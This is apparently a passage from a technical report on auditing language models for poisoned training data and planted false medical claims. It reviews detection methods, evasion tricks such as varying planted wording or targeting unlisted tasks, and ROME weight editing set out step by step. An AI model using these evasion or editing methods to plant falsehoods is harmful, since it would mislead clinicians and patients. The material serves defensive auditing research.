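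### Finding the task on which a model has changed

Poisoned examples are often a small minority. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested a method for this harder case. (This Sun is not the first author of *Weight Patching*.) The attacker wants a model to insert chosen content whenever it does a certain kind of task, such as mentioning Guatemala in nearly every poem. There is no trigger word, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the content.

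A common approach to unknown poisoning is to try to reconstruct the trigger. The researchers first tested this approach by running an existing trigger scanner on 18 of their poisoned models. The scanner flagged none of them because they had no trigger, although it did extract fragments of the planted content.

Their own method compares the suspect model with its base model in two stages, and doesn't need the weights of either. The first stage ranks 141 writing tasks, such as summarising a dialogue or making up questions about a passage, by how much the model has changed on them. Each task has up to 30 prompts. The base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens, and both models then read this same text. At each position, the auditor compares the probabilities p and q that the two models assign to the possible next tokens, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

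D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2.

D is 0 if the models agree exactly. With natural logarithms, it reaches 0.69 if they have no likely token in common. A task's score is the average of D over all positions and prompts. Using only the five most likely tokens from each model, plus one number for the rest, worked about as well as using the full probabilities.

Honest fine-tuning changes these probabilities too, so a high score is not a sign of poisoning. The second stage therefore takes the three highest-scoring tasks and collects 90 responses per task from each model, usually three for each of 30 prompts. The auditor searches the suspect model's responses for repeated strings of one to six words that never appear in the base model's responses. Each string must also contain at least one meaningful word that appears neither in the prompt nor in anything the base model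 wrote for that task. If such a string appears in at least 54 of the suspect model's 90 responses for a task (60%), the method reports poisoning.

### How often the method succeeds

Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. The planted content was an animal, a place, a name or a year, and the attacked task was writing a short verse, a long story or a line of dialogue. None of the content or tasks were medical. Each model was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, so about 1% to 5% of the data was poisoned.

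The method reported the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, or 54% overall. Many of the failures were on models where the attack hadn't worked well. The researchers call an attack successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of responses on the attacked task. Among the 53 successful attacks on Llama, the method found 45.

The link between attack success and detection is partly a result of the study's design, as the researchers acknowledge. They set the detection threshold at the same 60% that defines a successful attack, and they calculated both rates from the same responses. Once the auditor tests the right task, a successful attack that always uses the same new word will almost automatically cross the threshold. The first stage's performance is more informative, since it put the right task in its top three for 49 of those 53 models.

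The method rarely raised false alarms. It flagged one of 30 clean models, because the fine-tuned model kept writing "make sure" in its dialogue summaries. Of another 48 clean models, it flagged one or two, depending on the random seed. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since the researchers wrote some of the rules for excluding harmless strings after seeing false alarms on clean models from the same study. The method flagged none of the six clean models they trained later.

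The low false-alarm rate depends on the short list. When the researchers skipped the first stage and searched all 141 tasks for repeated new content, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. They also named the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models, because innocent phrases on other tasks often repeated more than the planted content did.

The first stage becomes less reliable when the clean training examples come from more tasks, much as ordinary text hides activation differences. In a smaller experiment with 12 poisoned models, the researchers kept the poison the same but drew the clean examples from 100 tasks instead of 20. Correct reports fell from 8 to 1, although most of the attacks still succeeded. Extending the short list from three tasks to ten raised correct reports back to 8. With 20 training tasks, however, the longer list lowered correct reports to 6 and produced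 a false alarm, so an auditor who doesn't know how many tasks were used in training can't tell which length to choose.

Access to activations didn't help. When the researchers ranked the tasks by how far the activations had moved from the base model's, the attacked task reached the top three for only 25 to 29 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 using token probabilities. It reached the top three for all 108 when they also compared the suspect model with cleanly fine-tuned ones. But in three cases where they had a clean model trained on the same task, this method ranked the task first in that model too, so it had detected training on the task rather than poisoning.

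These measurements only record how far the activations moved, whereas the Activation Difference Lens interprets the direction in which they moved. The lens might do better on these models, but they trained on at least 20 clean examples for every poisoned one, and a much lower ratio of ordinary text was enough to hide the false facts from it.

The method also has trouble if the attacker chose a task that isn't on the auditor's list. When the researchers removed the attacked task from the list of 141, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. An attacker can also evade detection by varying the wording. In one test, the planted content rotated among five names for the same thing. The attack still succeeded in more than 60% of responses, but no single name appeared often enough to cross the threshold.

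### A single drug claim and the 60% threshold

Suppose an auditor adds a task called "answer questions about drug safety" to the list, with 30 prompts about 30 different drugs. Someone has planted the false claim that metformin is safe in severe kidney impairment. One of the prompts happens to cover that claim, and the poisoned model gives the false answer every time.

One poisoned answer would barely change the first-stage score. Suppose the base model assigns 90% to "no" and 10% to "yes" at the decisive word, and the poisoned model reverses these probabilities. D at that position is 0.37, which adds about 0.0002 to the task's score when averaged over 64 positions and 30 prompts. Even if all 64 positions in that answer changed by as much, the score would rise by only about 0.012. In the Llama experiments, a typical task scored about 0.10 after fine-tuning, and a task needed well over 0.2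 to rank near the top.

Even if the drug-safety task made the short list, the false claim would appear in only three of the 90 responses (3%), well below the 60% threshold. To reach that threshold, the model would have to repeat the claim in answer to at least 18 of the 30 prompts. An attack that makes a model mention Guatemala in most of its poems produces this kind of repetition, but a false fact about one drug normally comes up only when someone asks about that drug.

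The false claim might not count as new content in any case. If the prompt mentions metformin and the base model has called any other drug safe, "Metformin is safe" contains no new word, so the search discards it. Claims that reverse a warning are among the most dangerous, and they tend to use the same words as the correct claim.

The method looks more promising for poisoning that changes advice to most patients. The poisoned Llama-3.3 70B described earlier added ibuprofen to warfarin for 94.5% of patients. An auditor with a suitable task on the list could find "ibuprofen" repeated throughout the responses, as long as the base model never mentioned it. The attack that increased MRI scans would be harder to catch, because "MRI" becomes ineligible if the base model orders even one.

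An auditor could instead write a separate set of 30 prompts for each drug, so that a false claim about one drug could dominate that drug's set. But covering a few thousand drugs would mean searching far more than the 141 tasks that produced false alarms on 21 of 30 clean models. The auditor would need a stricter rule, probably based on how often strings repeat in clean medical models. Each added drug would also lengthen the search, which took about 6.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor for 141 tasks on one model.

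### Finding an edit in the weights

A direct edit to the weights may be detectable without a predecessor model for comparison. An edit confined to part of one MLP block, like the medical ones described earlier, may leave a recognisable pattern.

Early detectors still required the auditor to supply the facts to test. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), for example, trained classifiers to separate edited facts from unedited ones using the model's activations and output probabilities. The classifiers worked reliably for two models and four editing methods, even with little training data.

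Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, instead try to read the false claim out of the edited weights. They concentrate on edits that change a single matrix (a table of weights) W into

W′ = W + uvᵀ,

where u and v are lists of numbers. Every row of the added part is a multiple of the same list v, so the edit is a very simple pattern on top of a complicated matrix. Editing also tends to make the new answer far more probable than an ordinary fact would be.

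The researchers make 600 edited copies of the matrix, each changing one fact, and put them into the model one at a time. The input is always the same five meaningless tokens. They then train other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the object of whichever edit it contains, such as "Friedrich Merz" for an edit that made him the chancellor of Germany. After training, the auditor inserts the suspect matrix and reads the output.

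On new edits involving the same kinds of relation as the 600 training edits, the method recovered the object 99% of the time for GPT2-XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. On kinds of relation missing from the training edits, the rate fell to 91% for Llama 3 and 87% for Qwen2.5. Edits to these two models, the newest tested, also stood out less. When the researchers split an edited matrix into a sum of simple patterns, the strongest pattern had a similarity to the edit of 0.98 out of 1 in GPT2-XL but only 0.20 in Llama 3.

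For a planted claim that aspirin treats cancer, this method would at best return "cancer". That would still be a big help to an auditor who had no leads, because they could then check which drugs the model recommends for cancer. The researchers also try to predict the relation from the weights, which would narrow the search further.

The 600 training edits all start from the original matrix, so the auditor would apparently need a clean copy of the model to make them. Anyone with a clean copy can find which matrix changed by subtracting one set of weights from the other, but this would not show what the change means. The method might then be used to translate the difference into a word.

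The main tests also made only one edit per model and used general facts rather than medical ones. An attacker who made a thousand edits or fine-tuned the whole network would leave a much messier pattern. Poisoned fine-tuning spreads small changes through many layers, so there is little reason to expect the recovered word to be right.

### Tests that require a known secret

Some statistical tests can show with near certainty that a model trained on particular data, but only if the tester already knows what to look for. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test for dataset owners. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both meaningless strings of tokens, and adds specially constructed text to the dataset. A model that trains on this text becomes likely to continue the secret prompt with the secret response.

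Because the response is random, the owner can calculate the exact probability of a match by chance. The experiments used a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens. If the owner checks the model's 20 most likely tokens at each step, and the model never saw the data, the correct token will be among them with a probability of 20/49,136, or about 0.04%. For a five-token response, the probability of matching all five is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Two matches out of five would occur by chance less than twice in a million attempts.

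A publisher of clinical guidelines could use this to show that a company had trained on its text. An auditor looking for an attacker's false claim can't use it, because only the attacker knows what was planted. The auditor also can't calculate such probabilities for a medical claim like "Metformin is safe", because the claim is not a random string and many unpoisoned models might produce it.

### Tracing a claim to the training documents

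Once any of these methods has produced a suspect claim, the most informative next step is to find the text the model learned it from. This requires access to the training data. Some tests are meant to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given document, but Bouaziz and colleagues cite work showing that they do little better than chance on large language models.

An auditor with access to the training data could search for every document that mentions metformin and kidney disease, separate those that support the false claim from those that contradict it, and check where and when the supporting ones appeared. If they were old European guidance, the model probably just learned outdated advice. If they were 300 pages from newly created websites, all published in the same week with nearly the same wording, an innocent explanation would be unlikely.

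Evidence of this kind can help show whether someone planted a false claim deliberately, which an auditor can't tell from the model's weights or answers. It is rarely conclusive, because honest publishers copy one another and a false sentence in a careless press release can spread to hundreds of pages within days. Records of who added a file to the training set, and when, may be more informative than the text. For a small fine-tuning set, the auditor might be able to identify the person who supplied the bad answers and ask them to explain.

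Finding a false sentence in the data also doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from it. If the fine-tuning set has a thousand examples, the auditor can check by removing the suspect ones, repeating the training from the clean predecessor and asking the question again. If the false answer disappears, the removed examples were very likely the cause. Small changes in the data can also flip an answer by chance, so it is worth repeating the training with the same number of random examples removed instead. Repeating pre-training would cost far too much. The best substitute is to test saved intermediate versions of the model, which narrows down the text to search.

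A search for the false sentence can miss the text that taught it to the model. In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, models learned a secret response to a prompt even though the response never followed that prompt in the training data. The researchers used a computer search to find other text that would adjust the weights in roughly the same direction as the secret itself, and this text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The secrets were random strings and the models had at most 1.4 billion weights, so it is unclear whether an attacker could plant a readable medical claim this way. The constructed text was chosen for its effect on the weights rather than its meaning, so it would probably look like gibberish to a person, and a filter for strange text might remove it before training.

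## Correct answers that hide an effect on decisions

A model can answer a direct question about a drug correctly and still recommend the drug to the wrong patient. Most of the methods described so far would miss this error, because they check the claims a model states. Tian and Rizoiu, whose bushfire posts were an earlier example of poisoning without a trigger, tested how well a model's answer about a fact predicts the decisions that depend on that fact. Most of their experiments are about capital cities, which are much easier to score than treatments.

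### One round of Guess the Capital

The researchers gave language models extra training on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then used the models in a guessing game. A board has eight cards, each with the name of a capital, including France's true capital and the false one from the training. A simple program has to pick France's capital using only the model's yes-or-no answers to seven questions. Each question is whether France's capital is one of four cities from the board. No question lists the whole board, and the model's training data doesn't mention the game.

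The researchers chose the groups of four so that any two cards' patterns of correct answers differ in exactly four places. The table shows three cards from one possible board and one set of answers a model might give.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin (false) | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
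| Madrid | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The model's answers | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Paris and Berlin have the same answers to questions 3, 4 and 7, so only the other four questions distinguish them. If the model gets only question 2 wrong, its answers differ from the Paris pattern in one place and the Berlin pattern in three, so the program still picks Paris. If three of the four answers fit Berlin, it picks Berlin. If only two do, as in the last row, Paris, Berlin and Madrid are all two answers away, and the program breaks the tie using the model's probabilities. It may pick Madrid, even though no training statement had Madrid as the capital of France.

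Some models tend to answer yes to every question. To cancel this out, the researchers also asked about the other four cities each time and combined the two results. The program's rule never changes, so on a given board it can pick a different card only if the model's answers differ.

### Why the control has to be trained too

Training on thousands of repetitive sentences can damage a model even if every sentence is true, so comparing a poisoned model with the same model before the extra training could not isolate the effect of the false statements. Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained a truthful twin for each poisoned model, with the same number of statements in the same order, the same sentence templates and the same random seed. The two models in each pair differ only in which capital the added statements name. For two of the models, they also trained another truthful version with a different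 seed, to see how often two unpoisoned models disagree.

One smaller experiment shows why a model trained on false text needs to be compared with a twin trained on truthful text. Llama-3.1-8B had to answer A or B to say which group of cities contained a country's capital. After training on false text, 648 of its 768 answers were unusable, which could be mistaken for serious harm from poisoning without the twin. After training on truthful text, all 768 were unusable because the model kept repeating a passage from that text, even though it had answered all 12 direct questions about capitals correctly.

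### False answers that seldom reached the game

In the main experiment, eight models were trained on 1,000 added statements per capital, with five runs for each model. Each direct question was the beginning of a sentence, and a model failed if it gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the truthful twin and the second for the poisoned model.

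| Model | False answers to direct questions (poisoned) | False capital picked in the game | True capital picked in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
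| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poisoned models failed 95.8% to 100% of the direct questions, but the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with them than with their truthful twins.

The program's tolerance for a wrong answer explains only part of this. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false capital's side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the truthful versions. When it had to choose one of the eight cities directly, it chose the false one 94.5% of the time. So the false training changed which city the model named much more than how it judged whether the capital belonged to a group, probably because naming a city is much closer to the training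 statements.

Counting only picks of the false capital would understate the damage. Gemma picked correctly 26.4 points less often and picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so most of its additional errors were other cities. In medicine, a planted claim about one drug might similarly lead a model to recommend a wrong drug that the attacker never mentioned.

### Correct answers that did not protect the decision

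With 500 false statements per capital, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 capitals in each of three runs). An auditor who asked for the capital directly would have found nothing wrong in those 15 cases. But in the 0.5-billion-weight model, they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which poisoning changed the pick from the true capital to the false one. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, they accounted for 12 of 18. Two truthful models differed in this way on an average of only 3 such boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

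The facts had passed the check only narrowly. In the smaller model, the log-likelihood difference described earlier fell from 18.4 to 0.15 per token for these capitals, so an auditor with token probabilities and a clean model for comparison would have noticed a large shift. But it didn't reliably show which capitals would change decisions in the game. Across the 11 capitals, its correlation with changed decisions ranged from −0.63 to 0.77, depending on the run and the model.

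A model may also write the false answer while giving the true one a higher score. Poisoned Llama-3.1-8B named the false capital in 17 written answers to one set of questions, and in 10 of those cases the true capital had the higher average probability per token. None of the three models tested this way wrote the true answer while giving the false one a higher score.

Making a model state an intermediate fact before it answers can also change the answer. The researchers asked three poisoned Qwen2.5-1.5B models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When one model had to give only the currency for Chile, it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin, then the euro. Across 231 such questions, the models gave an answer that fitted the false city 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they gave only the final answer.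 Just four prompts, all from one model, passed every check that the model had the necessary knowledge, so this shows only that the effect can happen. Still, asking a medical model to list the relevant facts before choosing a treatment could bring a planted claim into a decision that would otherwise have been correct.

### Eight points lost to true anatomy

Tian and Rizoiu also planted a medical falsehood, but they didn't test whether it affected treatment decisions. The spleen normally lies on the left side of the upper abdomen. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,800 documents that put it on the right, with matching changes to the nearby ribs and kidney, and trained a second copy of the model on 1,800 accurate versions. The two sets contained the words "left" and "right" equally often. Both models' training also included the same 1,200 unrelated documents. The poisoned model preferred the false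 answer to all 12 questions about the spleen's position, and the accurately trained copy preferred the true answer to all 12.

The researchers then gave the models MMLU, an exam of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The original model scored 77.4%, the poisoned model 69.3% (a loss of 8.0 points) and the truthful twin 69.6%. The gap between the twin and the poisoned model was only 0.2 points, and its uncertainty range includes zero. In anatomy, the original model answered 106 of 135 questions correctly, the twin 84 and the poisoned model 85. An auditor who compared the poisoned model only with the original might easily blame the false anatomy for the 21 lost answers, because the auditor would not see that the twin lost 22 with true anatomy.

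The exam also did not detect the falsehood. Only six questions mentioned the spleen, and all three models correctly answered the two about its position. The drop probably came from forgetting, which is common when a model trains further on narrow text.

Comparing a poisoned model only with the original can also hide a loss. In a similar experiment with one false capital, the researchers put five worked examples before each exam question. The poisoned model and the original both scored 72.1%, while the truthful twin improved to 73.2%. Comparing with a single twin can also mislead. When the researchers repeated the capital training with other seeds, one twin scored only 61.1%, so its poisoned partner looked more than ten points better.

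Ordinary medical training can also make a model less safe. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B less logically stable, worse at extracting information and less fair across patient groups, although its scores on unaltered cases did not reveal these problems. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three medical models with general counterparts and found little difference in average risk, but the medical models gave less risky dosing advice and some were more overconfident. A legitimate medical update is therefore likely to change a model's errors and may lower its scores, so a drop in scores is weak evidence of poisoning.

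### The false story without the false number

The researchers used real misinformation for the bushfire study. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people for bushfire-related offences, including 24 charged over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a small model on 100 passages from the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, mixed with other material. The appendix identifies the model as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the main text calls it Qwen3.5. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

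The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 from those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral text. Of those 15 answers, 7 included the number 183, so a search for "183" would have missed the other 8. Some of those 8 mentioned 13 or 133 arrests instead.

To separate the effect of the number from that of the wording, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the two independently. When the passages used the phrase "arrests for arson", the false arrest claim appeared in 58.3% of answers with the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% with 183. When the passages described charges over alleged arson, the claim never appeared, even with 183. Each figure comes from only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three runs.

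Decisions based on the false number did not improve when the models gave that number less often. The researchers asked the models trained on the false posts how many people the police had charged, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The correct figure is below both. During training, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Many replies had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds. The false posts aren't the only cause, since the models trained on neutral text also ended with 68 wrong results. After training on the corrected posts, there were 48.

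The medical equivalent might be a set of posts claiming that doctors exaggerate metformin's kidney risk and that the drug is safe down to an eGFR of 15. A model trained on them might give the correct limit of 30 when asked, but still describe the warning as overcautious in a letter to a patient. An auditor needs to check separately whether the model gives the correct limit and whether it plays down the risk.

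### What training on the true statements restored

After 2,048 more training steps on text that never mentioned the affected countries, false answers about their capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165. A hospital therefore can't rely on later updates to remove a planted claim if those updates don't cover the subject.

Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the false statements had entirely replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons, but in the game they picked it on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight cards. Comparison models trained without the false statements and then given the same correction picked it on 88.4%.

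Before the corrective training, the poisoned models still picked the true capital on 81% to 94% of boards, so the training seems to have broken decisions that mostly worked. Tian and Rizoiu describe the training as restoring the fact but not the decisions built on it. After it, the yes-or-no answers were close to chance. The planted answer didn't return, as the program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The cause is unknown, and the result comes from three runs of one small model. In similar tests with Llama and Gemma, correction damaged the decisions of the truthful twins too.

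The loss was much smaller when the researchers had added false statements alongside the true ones. Correction then raised the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, while the share of correct picks fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, with no consistent difference from the truthful twins. This case is probably the better guide for medicine, where the correct statements usually stay in the dataset. The correction was still incomplete, since the log-likelihood difference ended at about 5 for the poisoned models, compared with 13 to 17 for the twins.

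### Does this carry over to medicine?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted a false medical fact during training and then compared the model's treatment decisions with those of an otherwise identical model trained on accurate information. Several studies come close. Yang and colleagues, for example, measured recommendations for real patients and used models fine-tuned on clean data as controls, but they trained their models directly on bad recommendations instead of planting a false fact from which the models had to derive them.

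Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 models 500 patient cases, each with a real guideline excerpt and an altered copy. The models chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the most dangerous changes, such as removed warnings and wrong doses, they chose it 54% to 62% of the time. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) supplies reversed contraindications and compares the decisions with those made from clean evidence. Both papers put the falsehood in the material supplied to the model, so their results don't show what happens when the falsehood is in the model's weights.

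The closest test of inserting medical facts into a model's weights used true facts. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, took exam questions that three small models got wrong, edited the right answers into the weights, and tested the models on new clinical scenarios that required the same knowledge. For one of the two exams, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25% to 42% of the scenarios correctly, depending on which of the six editing methods was used. These figures may overstate how well the knowledge transferred, because the researchers had selected scenarios that the original model always got wrong, and an edit that only made the model choose at random among the four options would score about 25%.

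These results suggest that a planted medical claim may often not affect treatment decisions. However, the false capitals were taught with short, repetitive sentences, and the edits inserted only answers. Slocum and colleagues used more varied documents, and the facts they planted did carry over into practical tasks. But false statements made up about 35% of the training text in the main Qwen2.5 game experiments, far more than a realistic attacker could add to a large medical dataset. It's therefore hard to predict whether the effect on treatment would be larger or smaller than in the game.

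### The same gap in unpoisoned models

Even without poisoning, medical models often fail to apply knowledge they can state correctly. Cho, Zhang and Chunara (2026), in *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, built 2,015 cases in which a patient's allergy, other illness or other medicine can rule out the usual drug. Six large models scored 93% to 96% on MedQA but only 62% to 69% on these cases. The smaller Qwen3-8B avoided the newly unsafe drug 41% of the time. Fine-tuning it on exam-style questions raised its MedQA score by two points but left its avoidance rate almost unchanged at 40%, while fine-tuning it on treatment decisions raised that rate to 62%. The answer key comes from the PrimeKG knowledge graph, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the graph.

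*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, which recognised 71% to 90% of guideline recommendations that appeared in a conversation but followed only 22% to 63% when they had to continue the conversation themselves. Recognising advice is easier than producing it, which explains some of the difference. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found a narrower version of the problem. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer cases, the model gave the correct next step in its reasoning but didn't follow it in its final decision.

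A mismatch between what a model states and what it prescribes is therefore poor evidence of a planted claim on its own.

### Auditing treatment decisions

An audit could use pairs of cases that differ in one detail, such as the same patient with an eGFR of 22 and of 90. A model that applies the warning should change its treatment. For each pair, the auditor should record whether the model chose an appropriate treatment, the one the suspected claim favours, or another wrong treatment. The last group matters because most of Gemma's additional errors in the capital game were of this kind.

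The cases should also resemble the work the model will do. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented 300 false claims to eight models, both alone and inside routine writing tasks. The claims weren't specifically medical. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of them when they appeared alone but only 10.0% inside the tasks. The tasks discouraged unrequested comments, and the researchers tried up to ten versions of each, so the 10.0% figure is probably lower than it would be in normal use. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found a similar effect with disputed medical claims. General models supported them in 10% of answers to direct questions but in 31% when the question was worded as if the claim were true. An auditor could ask the model to write a discharge letter for a patient with poor kidney function whose medication list already includes metformin, and check whether it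 objects to the drug.

Detecting a small effect requires many cases. In the capital game, Llama-3.1-8B's picks of the false city rose from 1.1% to 2.8%. An auditor would need about 1,000 independent cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two models. That is feasible for a few suspect drugs but not for every drug in a pharmacy. Running both models on the same cases would probably reduce the number needed.

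The hardest part is obtaining a truthful twin. An auditor who has the training data, a clean earlier version of the model and a suspect set of documents could make one by replacing those documents with corrected versions and repeating the training. A suitable medical dataset for such experiments already exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses 6,000 questions, each with a harmful and a correct answer, and varies the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%.

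An auditor without access to the training data could use similar warnings about other drugs as a rough control. Suppose that after an update, a model prescribes metformin to 40% of patients who shouldn't have it, up from 10%. If the same error rose only from 10% to 15% for twenty comparable drugs, general damage from the update would explain about 5 of the 30 points. The other 25 would be specific to metformin, and the auditor could look for text about metformin that might have caused that increase.

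## Removing or correcting a planted claim

Suppose an audit confirms that a hospital's model approves metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 22, and the evidence suggests that somebody planted the claim. The hospital can replace the model, change its weights, or supply the correct fact each time someone asks. Only some of these remedies require knowing what the planted claim is.

| Remedy | What it requires | Must the claim be known? | What can go wrong |
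|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a clean predecessor | The earlier model | No | The hospital loses everything else the model has learned since |
| Repeat the training without the poison | A clean predecessor and the training data | No, but the poisoned text must be | Poison that nobody found goes back in |
| Edit the weights | The weights | Yes | The claim survives in other wordings or decisions, or similar drugs change too |
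| Train further on true statements | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Yes | Answers improve but decisions may not |
| Machine unlearning | The weights and the poisoned examples | No, but the examples must be | Much of the poison's effect may remain |
| Retrieval | A trusted reference and a search program | No | The claim stays in the weights |

### Going back to a clean version

Reverting to a version of the model from before the poisoning removes the planted claim, even if nobody has identified it. This is useful to a hospital that has good evidence of tampering but does not suspect any particular claim. Reverting also removes all the legitimate medical training the model has received since that version.

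The hospital could repeat that training without the poisoned text, but it would first have to find nearly all of that text. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data had been manipulated, retraining did not remove the harm even after 80% of the manipulated examples had been identified and left out. Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise note in *Potion* that the new model learns triggers from the poison left in the data.

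Both papers studied image classifiers, but missing some of the poisoned data is a worry for language models too. Finding and removing 80% of 1,500 poisoned documents would leave 300, more than the 250 that planted a trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiment, though planting a false medical fact may take more. If a fine-tuning set has only a thousand examples, someone can read them all, and retraining without the poisoned ones is then probably the best option.

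### Editing one fact, step by step

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact without retraining the model. Meng and colleagues warned that people could also use ROME to plant misinformation.

ROME treats one weight matrix W in an MLP block as a store of keys and values. At the last token of "metformin", the first part of the block produces a list of numbers k, the key. Multiplying W by k gives another list, the value, which the block adds to the activations. On this view, the value contains what the block has stored about metformin, so the repair should change that value without changing the values for other drugs.

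The repairer first computes metformin's key, k\*. Meng and colleagues put the subject after 50 short random texts and averaged the keys, so the result would depend less on the preceding words.

A search program then looks for a new value, v\*, that makes the model complete "Metformin in severe kidney impairment is" with "contraindicated". It also penalises changes in how the model continues "Metformin is a", so that the model still describes metformin as a diabetes drug.

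Finally, the repairer replaces W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)gᵀ / (gᵀk\*), where g = C⁻¹k\*.

C records how keys vary in ordinary text, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by

(gᵀk / gᵀk\*) × (v\* − Wk\*).

If the fraction is 0 for another drug, the edit doesn't affect it at this layer. If it is 0.2, that drug gets a fifth of the change meant for metformin. A drug with a very similar key could therefore pick up part of metformin's new warning.

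The formula isn't specific to kidneys, so the block produces roughly the new value wherever "metformin" appears, including in a question about a patient with an eGFR of 90. The search has to find a value that affects the answer only when kidney impairment is mentioned. The penalty on "Metformin is a" gives only limited protection, so an edited model might start rejecting metformin for everyone.

In 2,000 test edits to GPT-J, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, GPT-J gave the correct answer the higher probability in 83.0% of cases before editing and 78.9% afterwards. Fine-tuning a single layer changed the target fact every time, but reduced the figure for related subjects to 10.3%.

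ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. After an edit to a fact about a drug, a question that starts from the disease, such as which diabetes drug to avoid in severe kidney impairment, would need its own edit. ROME is also better suited to changing a single association than a set of related claims. If an attacker taught the model a false claim through thousands of documents giving reasons and consequences, changing how the model completes one sentence might leave those reasons in place.

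### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by tracing facts through the network. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether tracing helps, using 652 facts that GPT-J could state. For each layer, the researchers compared how strongly tracing pointed to it with how well editing it worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

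ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation in success probably comes from the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But tracing was also a poor guide when the researchers scored edits on reworded prompts or related subjects, and when they erased facts instead of replacing them. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from several others.

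Later results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing and editing results in two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between the two sets of results across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other.

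Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that tracing tends to find the parts of the network that turn a fact into an answer, rather than the parts that supply the fact. They looked instead for the layers that add the fact to the activations. For a set of athletes, these were the layers where a simple classifier rapidly got better at identifying the athlete's sport.

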